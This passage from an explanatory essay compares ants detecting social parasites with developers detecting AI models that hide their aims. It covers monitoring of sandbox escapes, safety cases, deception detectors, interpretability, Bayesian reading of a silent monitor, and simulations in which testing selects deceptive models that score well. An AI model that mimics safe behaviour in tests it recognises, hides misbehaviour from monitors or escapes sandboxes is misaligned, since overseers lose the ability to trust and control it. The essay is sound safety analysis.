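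The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### Asking for evidence of safety

A developer could instead refuse to proceed until it has positive evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training, but treats full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards.

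Requiring positive evidence that a model is safe would stop a model that had merely set off no alarms, just as a desirable-present rule, which admits only insects carrying the colony's cues, rejects a nearly blank insect. A strict colony would lose its callows, the newly emerged adults that carry few cues, but a developer would only delay some harmless models, which it could keep testing and release later. Reeve's model of acceptance thresholds suggests that a check should be stricter when rejecting a harmless individual does less harm, so developers can probably be more cautious than ants.

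If a safety case relies on good behaviour in tests that the model can recognise, a model that only mimics a safe one could produce the same evidence. Limits on what the model can reach do not depend in the same way on how trustworthy it seems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a layered approach that combines alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Sandboxes, like a colony's extra nests, can limit the damage from an intruder that nobody recognises, although AISI's experiment shows that they can fail too.

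### Models are not outsiders

A developer makes the model it inspects, whereas a parasite comes from outside the colony. Training that rewards good behaviour also teaches the model what good behaviour looks like, whatever else it has learned. A parasite that joins in grooming picks up the colony's odour in a similar way, from the workers that are supposed to detect it.

The developer's template is also less reliable than an ant's. A worker ant learns the colony odour from nestmates that are nearly all genuine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples of deceptive and honest models they need to test a detector properly. For instance, a model that lies after researchers ask it to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions.

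Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from the kind found in mimicry and camouflage. A stick insect misleads predators by its body shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. The caterpillars that change their hydrocarbons in different ants' nests are probably more like the opossum than the poker player. The insect analogy is therefore a better fit for a model that has learned an evasive habit than for one that plans its deception and adapts when the tests change.

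A model's goals are also harder to work out than an animal's. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, mate or escape danger, and use this to interpret what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which goals, if any, to attribute to a language model.

### Better tools than an ant has

Unlike ants, developers can run the same model many times and change one detail of its situation each time. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons to find out whether a model is responding to a simple trigger or to what someone else believes. In this respect, developers are more like the biologists who studied the silverfish than the worker ants, which could only react to the odour. The biologists could find out what the odour depended on by isolating silverfish and then returning some of them to young ants.

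Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. This might expose a copy that no behavioural test could catch, because aims that affect a model's behaviour must have some basis inside it. But Smith and colleagues note that those aims might not be represented in a way that is easy to find. Ferrara considers this kind of interpretability the least mature of the main detection methods for models as large as those now in use.

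### What a quiet monitor means

A trustworthy model gives a monitor little to flag, so the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if a model with hidden aims would probably have set one off. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of hidden aims after no alarm = odds before × *P*(no alarm, if hidden aims) / *P*(no alarm, if trustworthy)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model has hidden aims. A monitor would flag 80% of models with hidden aims and wrongly flag 5% of trustworthy ones. If it raises no alarm, the developer multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, and the chance of hidden aims falls to about 2.3%. But if the monitor is equally likely to raise no alarm for either kind of model, the ratio is 1 and the chance remains 10%.

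The absence of a flag could even be slightly suspicious. If the monitor flagged only 1% of models with hidden aims but 5% of trustworthy ones, the chance that a model has hidden aims would rise from 10% to about 10.4% when it wasn't flagged. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate without confirmed examples of deceptive models.

### Selection and training

Parasites evolve through natural selection, while training adjusts a model directly towards whatever the developer rewards. *Alignment of Language Agents* points out that designers control an AI system's objective, whereas biologists have to use an animal's fitness, which can be hard to measure, to infer what benefits it. A developer who finds that training favours deception can therefore change what they reward, but an ant colony has no such control over its parasites.

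This control can also backfire, because training may improve a model's performance on the developer's checks without making it trustworthy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that human control can favour apparent compliance or evasion even when no system is trying to deceive anyone.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats safety testing as selection on a population of models that inherit traits from one another. Most of the simulated approaches ended with deceptive models that scored well but had little real value. Improving the evaluators while also adapting the tests prevented this without a large loss of performance, which no single measure did. Whether this would hold in practice depends on how well the simulation represents real development. The varied odours of acorn ant colonies may be a parallel to adapting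 the tests, but they would have taken many generations to evolve, whereas a developer can change its tests between models.
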